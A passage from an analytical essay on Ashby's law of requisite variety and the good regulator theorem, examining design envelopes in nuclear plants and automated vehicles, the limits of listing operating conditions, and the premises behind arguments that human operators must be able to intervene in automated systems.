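The variety must also be in the right place. The same paper considers two rooms, each with its own thermostat. If the rooms need heat independently, there are four possible conditions, and the two thermostats can produce four responses. If an installer swaps the wires so that each thermostat controls the other room's heater, the system still responds differently to each condition, but each room gets heat only when the other needs it. The paper applies the same reasoning to government. A single national education policy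 cannot suit towns with different needs, while separate trade policies for each city would fail for lack of coordination.

Like the original law, the multiscale version can be used to prove that a system is unsuited to its environment, but never that it is suited. It also complicates any appeal to human resourcefulness, because people may have a great deal of variety but none at the scale required. For example, a roomful of inventive people may be unable to apply a large force within a second.

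### The good regulator theorem

Hollnagel describes the *good regulator theorem* as "another way of expressing" the law of requisite variety. Conant and Ashby's theorem, as stated in their paper's title, is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If the theorem were equivalent to the law, a designer with no model of some condition could not build a controller to handle it, and the safety argument would be very hard to reject.

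What Conant and Ashby proved is narrower. Their system can be in various states, each with a fixed probability. The regulator responds to each state, possibly at random, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state. In symbols, there is a mapping

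h : S → R

from the states S to the responses R.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes meets a certain state with a response that leads to outcome A, and sometimes with one that leads to outcome B. It could then use one response slightly more often and the other slightly less, so that the overall frequencies of A and B become more unequal. This always lowers the entropy. For example, if A and B were the only outcomes and each occurred half the time, a shift to 60 and 40 per cent would reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0.97. But an optimal regulator already has the lowest possible entropy, so no such state can exist. All its responses to any one state must lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator can keep one of them and drop the others.

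The "model" in the title is the mapping h. Our thermostat's mapping sends temperatures below 20 to "on" and all others to "off". A mapping can also send every state to the same response, so a regulator that does nothing counts as a model when no response makes any difference.

Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but say that these are all unnecessarily complex. This concession contradicts the "every" in their title, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. The theorem also uses "good" oddly, to mean low entropy, so an engine that always ran at the same wrong speed would count as optimally regulated. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that critics have found the definitions of "model" and "goodness" too loose, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) judges the premises highly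 unlikely to hold in real settings. For instance, the proof lets the regulator's response depend on the system's exact state, which real sensors seldom reveal.

The title has had more influence than the theorem. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which discusses machine consciousness, fully accepts that regulation requires an internal model and gives a thermostat as an example. Chin and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that a decision-maker must have a good model of the environment it tries to influence.

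Others have tried to prove something closer to the title. The LessWrong post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) describes a condition under which the simplest optimal regulator must build an internal model. The regulator receives some information early, can store only a limited amount of it, and later receives one of many possible tasks. To do well at whichever task it receives, it must keep what the early information revealed about the system and discard the rest.

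Virgo and colleagues instead changed what it means to have a model. They call a regulator good if, from suitable starting states, it keeps itself and its environment within an acceptable set of states forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. These beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop, for example, has no sensors and never changes state, so an observer can credit it with only one fixed belief, that the door is in one of the states from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin by building a model.

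Hollnagel therefore equates the two results too quickly. The law sets a minimum number of outcomes based on the numbers of disturbances and responses, and it applies to clumsy and random regulators as well as optimal ones. The theorem describes the simplest optimal regulator and gives no such minimum. In the mill engine with a three-position throttle, the simplest optimal regulator always chooses the same position for a given load. This satisfies the theorem, but at least three speeds still occur. Hollnagel's own remark that our understanding of a system is rarely a model in the formal sense makes the equivalence even harder to defend.

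### The premise that remains

Read correctly, the law implies that if a controller's responses, with the timing and force they have in practice, produce acceptable outcomes in only some of the operating conditions it meets, the outcomes in the rest will be unacceptable unless something else intervenes. Better programming can reduce the number of conditions with unacceptable outcomes, but not below the minimum that the coverage bound sets for that equipment. To get below that minimum, the designer has to provide more responses, make each response serve more conditions, or accept a wider range of outcomes.

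The residual-variety argument needs this premise to get from a missing response to a bad outcome. The premise is sound, but it gives no reason to believe that any real controller has residual variety. The number of situations in the world doesn't show this, since many of them may need no separate response. The designer's failure to list them doesn't show it either, since the thermostat copes with guests nobody expected. To show that an aircraft or a power plant has residual variety, someone has to establish that it will meet conditions for which its controller's responses are wrong, too late or too weak.

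## Why designers cannot list every operating condition

People who argue that real controllers have residual variety usually start from the designers' lists of operating conditions, which are incomplete for any large system. The more of the missing conditions the design handles anyway, the less residual variety the gaps create.

### Design envelopes in practice

Engineers describe a design envelope by naming events, setting limits on a few quantities, or both. They seldom list every operating condition it includes.

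For a nuclear power plant, this description is the *design basis*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it in its 2018 safety glossary as the range of conditions and events "taken explicitly into account" in the design, so that the plant can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. Engineers list *postulated initiating events*, such as a burst steam pipe or a stopped pump, and calculate what the plant would do after each. In its guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, the IAEA asks them to cover normal operation, upsets expected during operation, design-basis accidents, and more severe conditions, including some in which the core melts.

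The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses similar terms in its glossary. It defines a design-basis accident as one that a plant must withstand without losing the systems that protect public health and safety. Beyond-design-basis accidents are sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them too unlikely. So some conditions lie outside the envelope because designers thought of them and left them out.

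The maker of an automated vehicle specifies an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it intends the driving system to work. Standard J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, defines the term and includes limits on geography, weather, time of day and features of the road or traffic. A maker might allow its system to drive on mapped streets in one city, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, but not in snow. These limits restrict a few conditions and leave all others open. If a mattress slides off a lorry on a dry afternoon, the car is still inside its domain, even if no engineer considered that case. The stated domain can therefore be much larger than the set of conditions that anyone designed for and tested.

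Events inside and outside an envelope also differ in who is ready for them. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, argue that people who control complex plants need enough flexibility to deal with contingencies the designer could not anticipate. Their approach to control-room displays, *ecological interface design*, distinguishes three classes of event:

- *Familiar* events happen often, so operators can rely on skill and experience.
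- *Unfamiliar but anticipated* events are rare, but designers foresaw them and supplied a procedure, a display or an automatic response.
- *Unanticipated* events are unfamiliar to the operators and nobody has prepared for them, so the operators must improvise and may get it wrong.

According to Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, studies show that unanticipated events are the greatest threat to hospitals, power plants and similar workplaces. This is plausible, but selection bias probably explains part of this finding. Prepared responses stop many anticipated events from becoming accidents, so unanticipated events will be over-represented among the accidents researchers study.

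### Combinations multiply

Suppose thirty factors in a car journey can each take two values, such as whether the road is wet or dry and whether the left-hand camera works. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or 1,073,741,824. A simulator that ran one combination every second would need 34 years to run them all. Each further factor doubles the total, and most real factors have more than two values.

This number can also overstate the difficulty of testing. If every fault requires at most two particular factors to coincide, eight tests are enough. An engineer can choose eight settings of the thirty factors so that every pair of factors appears in all four of its combinations. These tests would miss some faults that require three factors to coincide. The difficulty therefore depends on how many factors must coincide to cause a fault, and an engineer cannot learn this by counting the combinations.

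Hollnagel says that procedures fall short particularly because their writers think about single components and single failures. The IAEA guide is meant to correct this habit. If an event begins with the failure of part of the electrical system, engineers must assume that all the equipment powered by that part is lost too. If it begins with an earthquake, they must assume the failure of everything that cannot withstand the earthquake and is not protected from it. They must consider whether one cause could start accidents at several reactors on the same site. They must also analyse a plant that is already shut down, perhaps with some instruments off, equipment under repair and the containment open.

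The IAEA tells designers to include other combinations if judgement and calculation suggest they could cause an accident, and to classify them mainly by likelihood. This makes the list manageable, but it depends on estimates that are easy to get wrong. Two independent failures that each occur on one day in a thousand will coincide on one day in a million. But if a flood can cause both, they may coincide every time there is a flood.

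Some combinations also build up slowly. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* describes apparently unrelated events, practices and influences that come together over time and suddenly produce a startling state. Its example is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. The PRA in the title is *probabilistic risk assessment*, the practice of estimating how often each sequence of failures will occur.

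### Conditions too rare to appear in the record

A company could rely less on foresight by recording the conditions its vehicles encounter, but the record will contain common conditions many times and miss most of the rare ones. A condition that occurs on one trip in ten million has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a record of a million trips. If there are 1,000 conditions this rare, the record will miss about 905 of them. Yet a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day will encounter one of the 1,000 about ten times a day.

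The company can estimate how often its vehicles will meet unrecorded conditions without knowing what those conditions are. Alan Turing devised the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose the record contains N trips, each of which belongs to some type, and N₁ of the types occur exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

chance that the next trip is of an unseen type ≈ N₁/N

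This is because N₁ of the N trips in the record are of a type that occurs only once, and each of those would have been new to someone who had seen only the other trips. If the next trip comes from the same source as the earlier ones, its chance of being of a new type is therefore about N₁/N.

For example, if a million trips include 400 types that occur exactly once, the estimate is 400 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.04 per cent. If a fleet makes 100,000 trips a day, about 40 of them will be of a type that never occurred in the million. The number of types that occur more than once doesn't affect the estimate.

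The estimate assumes that trips are independent draws from a fixed mixture of conditions. One snowstorm can break the independence by making thousands of trips alike, and opening a service in a second city can change the mixture. A record that covers only summer gives very little information about conditions in January.

The estimate also assumes that someone has sorted the trips into types correctly and consistently. If the company records the temperature to a tenth of a degree and the position of every parked car, no two trips are alike and the estimate is 100 per cent. If it records only "day" or "night", the estimate is zero. The most useful types would group conditions that the same response can handle, as Ryan recommended for counting disturbances. Sensor errors may also hide new conditions. If an overturned lorry registers as open sky on the cameras, the software may classify the trip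 as a familiar type.

Finally, the result is the combined frequency of all the missing types. The 40 trips a day might come from a few dozen types or from many thousands that are each extremely rare. Finding and fixing ten types would make a large difference if there were a few dozen, but almost none if there were thousands.

### Systems that change after the design is finished

Even a complete list would go out of date. Naikar and Elix describe complex workplaces as *open systems*, whose conditions change because of internal factors, such as technical malfunctions and staff shortages, and external ones, such as the economy and the weather. Their examples of events that nobody can fully predict include a new kind of military threat and a chain of supplier collapses after a natural disaster. Military threats are especially hard to design for because an enemy can study a finished design and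 look for an attack that it does not cover. Records of earlier attacks may therefore be a poor guide to the next one.

Hollnagel (2008), in *From protection to resilience*, offers a way to judge whether a system stays still long enough for anyone to describe it. He calls a system *tractable* if it meets four conditions:

- People know the principles by which it works.
- A description of it does not contain too many details.
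- They can complete the description fairly quickly.
- The system does not change while they are doing so.

He considers the last condition the most important, and roughly a synthesis of the other three. If people only partly understand a system and have to include a great many details, describing it takes so long that the system changes before they finish. An engineer could describe Watt's governor in an afternoon, and it wouldn't change in that time. But suppose a safety team needs two years to describe how the departments of a hospital work together, and each month some ward changes its equipment, software or staffing. The hospital will have changed 24 times by the time the team finishes.

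Hollnagel calls such systems *intractable* and says they now include most systems of interest for industrial safety. His conditions have no thresholds, so two analysts could disagree about whether a particular plant is tractable. But the conditions explain why extra effort may not help. A team that describes the system in more detail also takes longer, which gives the system more time to change.

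Hollnagel contrasts two idealised views of safety. In *Theory W*, systems are safe because designers can foresee every contingency, procedures are complete and correct, and people behave as they were trained to. In *Theory Z*, systems are safe because people notice when something is going wrong, make up for flaws in the design and adapt procedures to the situation. He thinks the assumptions behind Theory W were not unreasonable between about 1965 and 1985, when engineers developed most of today's safety methods. This may be too generous, since the Three Mile Island accident happened in the middle of that period.

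He concludes that nobody can write precise procedures for an intractable system, because it cannot be completely described, and that people must therefore vary what they do. The first conclusion is reasonable if "precise" means correct in every detail of every situation. But a controller may not need such a procedure, as we saw with the thermostat.

Under the IAEA guide, designers should revise the list of initiating events as the design and safety analysis proceed, add what operators of the same plant or similar ones have learned, and have the list reviewed periodically throughout the plant's life. These reviews reduce the problem, but the plant still operates with an old list between reviews.

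### What designers can imagine

Designers leave out many conditions only because nobody thought of them, even though the conditions are neither especially rare nor new. Adamski and Westrum (2003) proposed the term *requisite imagination*, by analogy with requisite variety, for the skill that prevents such omissions. Hollnagel explains it as the ability to imagine the key aspects of the future for which one is planning or designing. The analogy is loose, since there is no unit of imagination and no theorem about how much of it a design team needs. But imagination and variety are connected in practice, because designers usually provide special responses only for conditions they have imagined.

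Hollnagel distinguishes *work-as-imagined*, what designers think can happen, from *work-as-done*, what actually happens. The people who write procedures for pilots and air traffic controllers can draw only on a limited set of past events and whatever else they can imagine. They also tend to learn about actual work late, after several layers of management have filtered and interpreted the reports.

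The IAEA guide recommends several methods for imagining operating conditions more systematically. In a *hazard and operability study*, a team goes through the plant one section at a time and asks what would happen if, for instance, the flow in a pipe stopped, became too large or reversed. In a *failure modes and effects analysis*, engineers take each component, list the ways it could fail and trace the consequences. The guide also advises comparing the list with those for similar plants, but warns against copying their omissions.

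These methods turn up many conditions that experts would miss in an ordinary discussion. But they rely on drawings and descriptions of the plant, so they can easily miss anything those leave out. For example, a study of the pipes and valves is unlikely to reveal that workers regularly prop open a fire door because the corridor gets hot.

Designers and owners sometimes foresee a condition but do not act on it, so better imagination would not fix every gap. By 2011 the Tokyo Electric Power Company assumed that a tsunami at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant would be no higher than about 6 metres. Its engineers had calculated in 2008 that one might reach 15.7 metres, but the company did not build defences against a tsunami of that size. The tsunami of March 2011 reached about 14 metres and led to the meltdown of three reactors.

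### How the vehicle standard treats unknown hazards

The makers of automated vehicles have a standard that openly assumes their lists are incomplete. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, in 2022. It deals with vehicles that cause danger although nothing in them has broken. For example, a camera in perfect order may fail to pick out a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard divides driving scenarios according to whether engineers know about them and whether the vehicle would behave hazardously in them:

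| | Vehicle behaves safely | Vehicle behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers know the scenario** | Keep it that way when the design changes | Improve the design or restrict its use, then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Engineers do not know the scenario** | No action needed | Search for such scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving on public roads, running simulations with randomly varied conditions, and watching for trouble after the vehicle goes on sale. Once they find one, they can treat it like any other known hazard, for example by adding a response or narrowing the operational design domain to exclude it. The standard requires an argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from the remaining unknown scenarios is low enough, but not proof that none remain.

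The Good–Turing estimate can contribute to such an argument if engineers apply it only to types of trip in which the vehicle behaved hazardously. Suppose three such types each occurred exactly once in a million trips. The chance that the next trip will be of a hazardous type not seen before is then about three in a million, or roughly one trip every three days in a fleet making 100,000 trips a day. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on so few cases.

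A record with no hazardous trips also leaves the true rate uncertain. If a million independent trips include no hazardous behaviour, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about three in a million. Lowering that limit to one in 100 million would require about 300 million trips without hazardous behaviour, which would take the fleet more than eight years. Each significant software update during that time would cast doubt on the earlier evidence, because the new software might respond differently.

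### Unlisted conditions that the design covers

Most of the 40 unfamiliar trips a day in the earlier example may end without trouble. If the vehicle's ordinary responses are good enough on 99 per cent of them, it handles two trips badly every five days. If they are good enough on only 90 per cent, it handles four badly every day, which is ten times as many, even though the number of unlisted conditions is the same.

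Nuclear engineers design for events they have not listed. The IAEA guide groups three events as "loss of main feedwater": one main feedwater pump stops, all of them stop, or the feedwater system breaks at a point that valves can isolate. All three threaten the plant in a similar way and need similar equipment to make it safe, so engineers analyse one sequence severe enough to represent the whole group. If a contractor closes the wrong valve and cuts off the feedwater, the plant may be safe even though this event was never on the list. In terms of the coverage bound, the designers have found a response with a large k.

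Safety margins work in a similar way. In what the IAEA calls the conservative approach, engineers assume unfavourable values for the starting conditions and physical models, then check that the plant stays within its limits. If it does, they expect it to do so in many similar but milder situations too. This was the usual method in early safety analysis, partly because it compensated for gaps in knowledge.

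Margins are reliable only when designers know which direction is worse. For instance, colder cooling water removes more heat from a reactor, but in common designs it can also increase the reactor's power. The IAEA warns that pessimistic assumptions may hide an important phenomenon or cancel one another out. It now advises against the fully conservative approach except where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. It favours more realistic models combined with cautious assumptions or explicit estimates of uncertainty.

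Display designers can also help operators handle events the designers have not listed. A conventional display supports the steps of a particular task, so it may not help much when the task no longer fits the situation. Vicente and Rasmussen instead recommend showing operators the constraints that govern the plant, including the conservation of mass and energy, which hold during every fault. If more water enters a tank than leaves it and the level still falls, an operator can infer a leak without a procedure for it. Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2014) report in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* that applications of this approach have raised several usability concerns, so designing around constraints does not guarantee a good display.

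Bounding analyses, margins and feedback are ready-made solutions to many events that nobody can predict. Naikar and Elix therefore go too far when they write that designers cannot give workers ready-made solutions for such events. But designers cannot check in advance that these solutions will work in every event they have failed to predict.

Plants also have several layers of protection in case one fails, an arrangement called *defence in depth*. The IAEA glossary describes five levels, from preventing faults, through controlling accidents, to limiting the harm from a release of radioactive material. A strong containment building can hold back radioactive material after many different accidents, including some that nobody listed. According to the glossary, each level must be effective independently of the others. An unlisted condition, or a listed one of unexpected size, is most dangerous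 when it defeats several levels at once. At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami then disabled nearly all the emergency generators and much of the equipment for distributing electricity.

Since that accident, engineers have paid more attention to what happens just outside the design basis. The IAEA's *Evaluation of design robustness of nuclear installations against external hazards* measures robustness by the margins that remain when an external event exceeds the design basis. Engineers can ask how high floodwater could rise before the plant lost cooling, without first deciding what might cause the flood. They have found residual variety if a few extra centimetres of water would disable both the main and the reserve power supplies.

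## The safety argument, premise by premise

Safety researchers have argued since at least the early 1980s that operators must deal with the conditions that margins, feedback and layers of protection do not cover. They reached this conclusion in different ways, and some of them did not use Ashby's law.

### Operators who finish the design

In *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems* (1982), Jens Rasmussen and Morten Lind of Risø National Laboratory in Denmark described the control of a modern plant as the joint work of its designer, its automatic control system and its operators. The designer does this work in advance by specifying how the automatic system will behave and writing instructions for the operators. In an emergency, the operator has to design a control strategy on the spot.

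They also distinguished three levels of human performance. *Skill-based* performance, like steering a car, needs little conscious control. In *rule-based* performance, someone recognises a familiar situation and applies a known rule or instruction. In *knowledge-based* performance, no rule fits, so the person makes a new plan by reasoning from a mental model of the plant. Only knowledge-based performance is clearly adaptation in the sense used here. Much of what people do in a control room is therefore a prepared response, which a machine might carry out just as well.

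Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) explained in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems* that a designer cannot foresee the right response to every disturbance, and so needs a "representative on site" who can take over competently. The operator completes the design for the particular situation, which Naikar and Elix call finishing the design.

For example, designers may sort pipe breaks into small and large and write instructions for each. A real break may fit neither category well, or it may happen while a pump that the instructions rely on is dismantled for maintenance. Rasmussen and Goodstein concluded that operators who follow such instructions strictly will be unreliable. They wanted operators to treat the instructions as recommended practice and adapt them to the event.

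Rasmussen and Lind called the traditional approach, in which designers automate whatever they understand and leave the rest to people, "clearly inadequate", even when the operators have detailed instructions. Rasmussen and Goodstein proposed a computer that would check the plant's measurements against one another and against the conservation of mass and energy, then show operators where the plant had departed from its normal state. The computer could locate a fault that no designer had foreseen, and the operators would decide what to do about it. So even in this early version of the argument, machines help with unforeseen conditions. This version also doesn't depend on Ashby, whom Rasmussen and Goodstein do not cite.

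### Human complexity and Theory Z

The organisational theorist Karl Weick argued in *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987) that as organisations and their technologies become more complex and more prone to accidents, organisations must increase human complexity to match. On this view, accidents happen when people are not complex enough for the system they run. Using examples from air traffic control and NASA, he recommended better communication, more delegation of responsibility, and storytelling, which can teach people about errors they have not yet encountered.

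"Match" is a stronger requirement than the law's, since a crew does not need a separate response for every state of a plant. But Weick was right to look for variety in groups as well as individuals. According to a summary by Psych Safety, he and two colleagues later said that reliable organisations cultivate requisite variety through divergent perspectives. Adding operators may help little if they all have the same training and look at the same display, but five operators with different experience may recognise a condition that any one of them would miss.

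Hollnagel used the contrast between Theory W and Theory Z to argue about variation in how people work. Theory W assumes that procedures are complete and designers foresee everything, so variation is a threat that managers try to suppress with barriers, interlocks, rules and training, or by replacing people with automation. Under Theory Z, procedures are incomplete, and people vary their work to fit the situation in front of them. Their time and resources are limited, so their adjustments are approximate, and the habits that usually produce good results sometimes combine to cause an accident.

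He therefore wants managers to dampen variation that could get out of control and encourage variation that leads to success. The two are easier to tell apart in hindsight. A shortcut that saves ten minutes a shift can look like skill for ninety-nine shifts and then cause an accident on the hundredth.

Hollnagel presents both theories as idealisations, and the failure of Theory W would not prove Theory Z. A designer can admit that nobody foresees every contingency without relying on improvisation. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026) gives the example of lifeboats, which shipbuilders can provide without predicting every cause of sinking.

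In 2008 Hollnagel argued that adaptable people are needed mainly because modern systems change before anyone can finish describing them. His 2024 article in the magazine *HindSight* starts instead from Ashby's law, and contrasts the limited experience and imagination of procedure writers with a potentially unlimited set of future events. People at work compensate for this limit by learning from experience and from one another, which adds to their requisite variety.

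Hollnagel overstates the law by saying that the variety of outcomes can fall only if the regulator's variety rises. A heavier flywheel also reduces the variety of outcomes, without adding to the regulator's. And an unlimited set of events may need only a few responses, as the thermostat showed. His account of who learns is more persuasive. He says that organisations learn slowly and mostly learn what to avoid, and that senior managers may wait months or years to find out whether a recommendation worked. His argument therefore supports relying on pilots and controllers much more than on the organisations that employ them.

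### Graceful extensibility

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how people work with complex technology, tried to derive the need for adaptation from more general assumptions. His *theory of graceful extensibility*, published in 2018, assumes that resources are always finite and that change continues. In the blog post *There is no escape from the adaptive universe*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2020) argues that surprise follows from these two assumptions, so it does not have to be assumed separately. Builders always have limited time and staff, so they make compromises, and later changes that nobody could predict invalidate what they assumed.

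This derivation has a gap. Finite resources imply that a system can handle only a limited range of conditions, but conditions might never change enough to fall outside that range. If a mill adds one spinning frame every ten years, its engine's governor may wear out before the load exceeds what the governor can handle.

Woods observes that people find new uses for whatever works well, which fills the gap in many cases. Lecture slides by Woods (2019) describe a software service whose builders imagined one kind of use. Other developers wrote programs that relied on it in different ways, and these programs caused failures that nobody had expected or prepared for. This pattern is probably common, but it is a generalisation from cases and does not follow from the two assumptions.

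The theory's central terms describe what happens near the edge of a system's range. A system is *brittle* if its performance collapses quickly there. It is *saturated* when it has used up its range of responses. *Graceful extensibility* is a system's ability to extend that range when a surprise pushes it towards or past its limits.

Suppose an emergency department has 20 beds. If the twenty-first patient gets no care until a bed is free, the department is brittle. If the staff notice at the seventeenth patient that beds are running out, call in colleagues and open another room, they may be able to treat 26 patients. They have to start before they are sure they need to. Woods draws the same lesson from urban firefighting, where commanders who wait until they are certain they need more crews ask for them too late. Commanders also try to keep some crews in reserve for the next surprise.

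The theory consists of ten statements that Woods calls *proto-theorems*. They concern how a unit manages the risk of saturation, how neighbouring units help or hinder it, and how units can overcome the limits of their perspectives. Unlike Ashby's law, these are broad claims about the world that evidence could contradict.

*Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) compared patterns from the theory of graceful extensibility with the history of the Fyra V250, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels. The train entered commercial service in December 2012, after years of delay, and was out of service less than six weeks later, after one train lost a base plate because of ice and others had repeated faults. The researchers coded 430 items from reports, videos and internal memos, narrowed them to 176, and found that most of the patterns matched.

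This is weak support, because Moerman and colleagues picked the train as an example of failed adaptability. One failure cannot show whether the same patterns also occur in projects that succeed. They call their own study a first attempt to assess the theory.

Woods applied the theory to safety management in a chapter of *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (Le Coze and Journé, 2024). He contrasts organisations that "plan and conform" with those that "plan and revise". Both need plans, partly because people recognise an anomaly by comparing events with what they expected from the plan. But he argues that events will eventually exceed the limits of every plan and automatic system, and that people "with the right help" supply the extra capacity to adapt.

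### Hochstein's short version

Another blog post, *There is no escape from Ashby's Law* (Hochstein, 2020), makes the whole argument in a few paragraphs. Hochstein begins with a controller that balances a pole on a cart. The pole can tip only forwards or backwards, and the controller measures the tilt and moves the cart to correct it. If the pole can also tip sideways, like a broomstick on someone's palm, the same controller will let it fall.

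Software engineers, Hochstein continues, build controllers for computer systems but cannot imagine every state those systems will get into. The hardest states to imagine are those caused by changes other people will make later. When the software meets such a state and fails, it alerts an engineer, who eventually works out what happened and fixes it. Hochstein grants that people are subject to Ashby's law too, but says they can revise their mental models of the system in ways that software cannot, and so can adapt where software cannot.

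The controller in his example fails more because its responses are unsuitable than because it has too few. With a million forward and backward positions, it would still drop the broomstick, because it neither measures nor corrects a sideways tilt. He also adopts the strict version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as many states as the system it controls. Responding "eventually" is good enough for many websites, which can be down for an hour without endangering lives, but a pilot may have only seconds to act.

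### The five premises

The argument that these authors share, or come close to sharing, has five premises:

1. During its life, the system will meet operating conditions for which its designed controller has no adequate response.
2. The controller will not form adequate responses to those conditions while it operates.
3. When the controller has no adequate response and nothing else intervenes, the outcome will be unacceptable.
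4. People can form adequate responses to some of those conditions in time.
5. Nothing else available can do so.

The conclusion is that whoever builds or runs the system must keep people able to act. The premises are of different kinds, and the authors do not all rely on them equally:

| Premise | Kind of claim | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Some conditions have no adequate response | Empirical, about one system and its surroundings | All of them |
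| 2. Designed responses are fixed | Empirical, about the controller | Hochstein in full; Woods needs only that automatic systems are brittle at their limits |
| 3. Uncovered conditions reach the outcome | Mathematical, once someone has settled what each response produces | Hollnagel and Hochstein, who cite the law; the others assume something like it |
| 4. People can form new responses | Empirical, about people and their working conditions | All of them |
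| 5. Nothing else available can | A judgment about present technology | Hochstein most openly; Rasmussen and Goodstein need only that operators do some of this work better than the alternatives |

Most of these authors defend the claim that designers' lists of conditions are incomplete. Premise 1 is stronger, because a controller may handle unlisted conditions well. Whether the premise is true also depends on the system. It is probably false for some simple thermostats, at least in the houses they were made for, and very likely true for an airliner over thirty years of service.

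Premise 2 is true of Watt's governor, but it was already doubtful as a general rule when Rasmussen began writing about operators. In 1982, Rasmussen and Lind listed computers with "adaptive or heuristic programs" among the designer's options. This did not weaken their case for a better division of work between people and computers, because that case did not depend on computers being rigid.

### What the law contributes

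Ashby's law supports only premise 3. Part of that premise is true almost by definition, because a condition lacks an adequate response when the controller's response to it leads to a bad outcome. Beyond that, the law implies that rearranging the existing responses cannot always help, because no program can cover more conditions than the coverage bound allows.

In principle, the law could also establish premise 1. An analyst who knew that a plant would meet more conditions than this bound allows its controller to cover could prove that residual variety exists. None of these authors gives such a count for a real system. They rely instead on evidence from accidents, the limits of imagination and the pace of change.

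The law also gives no reason to prefer people, since it applies equally whether a person, a program or a committee chooses the responses. Flach (2012), in *Complexity*, used the law to conclude that classical hierarchical and feedback controllers are inadequate for unanticipated variability in complex work. He suggested looking at other kinds of control, such as self-organising systems, which need not consist of people. The argument needs premises 4 and 5 to get from an unmet condition to a human operator.

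### Why a person might succeed where the controller fails

An operator and an automatic controller often act through the same valves and switches, so it is not obvious how premise 4 could be true. It may be true because the operator can choose a combination of settings that the program never would. If the program uses only 50 of the 1,024 combinations on a panel of ten switches, one of the other 974 may suit the present condition. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the operator increases the equipment's effective variety without changing its intrinsic variety, though a better program could do the same.

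Operators can also use things that the controller is not connected to. They can carry a portable pump to a flooded room, telephone a neighbouring plant, or close a jammed valve with a spanner. These actions add columns to Ashby's table. Reprogramming the controller could not match them, though a machine with arms, a telephone line and enough understanding of the plant might.

Logic alone shows only that operators could find such responses. Determining whether they do so often and quickly enough requires studies of real and simulated emergencies.

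Premise 5 has to rule out every source of new responses other than people, so it can become false without any change in people. Woods is the most confident about it. In his chapter for Le Coze and Journé, he writes that 1980s studies of people working with artificial intelligence and advanced automation found the machines brittle "regardless of the underlying technology". He adds that developers in each later wave wrongly believed their newer algorithms were not brittle.

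This is a good reason to distrust the next such announcement, but it generalizes from earlier technologies, so its strength depends on how closely a new controller resembles the old ones. Controllers that train on very broad data, or change their responses during operation, challenge premises 2 and 5 directly. A controller can also be brittle at its limits and still cover a wide range of conditions within them. Two controllers may both collapse at the edge of their range, but one may reach that edge every week and the other once in fifty years.

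### What people need in order to act

Even if all five premises are true, people in the control room can help only if they have the information, time, authority and means to form a response and carry it out.

The information operators lack is often the reason for a design decision. Rasmussen and Goodstein observe that manuals usually describe how equipment behaves but seldom explain why the designer chose it. An operator deciding whether to override an *interlock*, a device that blocks certain actions, needs to know what danger it guards against. The engineer who knew may have moved to another job, leaving the explanation in the minutes of an old project meeting. Rasmussen and Goodstein suggested storing such reasons in a computer system that operators could consult.

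Rasmussen and Goodstein accept that some emergencies develop too fast, or have consequences too serious, to leave to human control, and that designers should automate the response. But designers rarely trust the automatic system completely, so they ask operators to watch it and intervene if it fails. The operators then need to understand the protection system well enough to judge it during emergencies that develop too fast for them to control.

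People may know what to do but lack the authority to do it. Naikar and Elix describe a fire department whose rules prohibit crews from attacking a fire from opposite sides, because one crew can push the fire towards the other. Firefighters there have still used this tactic deliberately, and the department regards such improvisations as legitimate if they serve its goals and are unlikely to hurt anyone. In an organisation that punishes every departure from procedure, people may still adapt but hide it. Woods warns that managers then lose the evidence that their plans no longer fit.

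Means include working equipment, spare staff and controls that a person can reach. If only the computer can move a valve, an operator who understands why it should close still cannot close it.

A shortage of any one of the four can make the response fail, even if the other three are present. Suppose each is present in 80 per cent of the events that need a human response. If they are independent, all four are present in only 41 per cent of those events. In practice they may fail together, since a power cut can both darken the displays and stop the pumps.

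A sixth premise, which most versions of the argument leave unstated, is that giving people the power to intervene prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose an automatic protection system acts correctly in 10,000 events and wrongly in 20. If operators step in successfully in half of the 20, they prevent ten accidents. But if they also override one in every 1,000 correct actions, and each of these mistakes leads to an accident, they cause ten. The plant would be just as safe if nobody could override anything. Rasmussen and Goodstein named mistaken overruling as one of the major prediction problems in safety assessment. A designer can sometimes reduce this harm by letting operators start protective actions but not cancel them, though operators then can't prevent accidents that require cancelling an action.

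### Does the argument prove too much?

People are finite regulators too. If a limited set of responses guarantees that a machine will eventually meet something it cannot handle, the same seems to be true of an operator, a crew or an organisation. The argument would then count equally against every regulator, so it would give no reason to prefer one to another.

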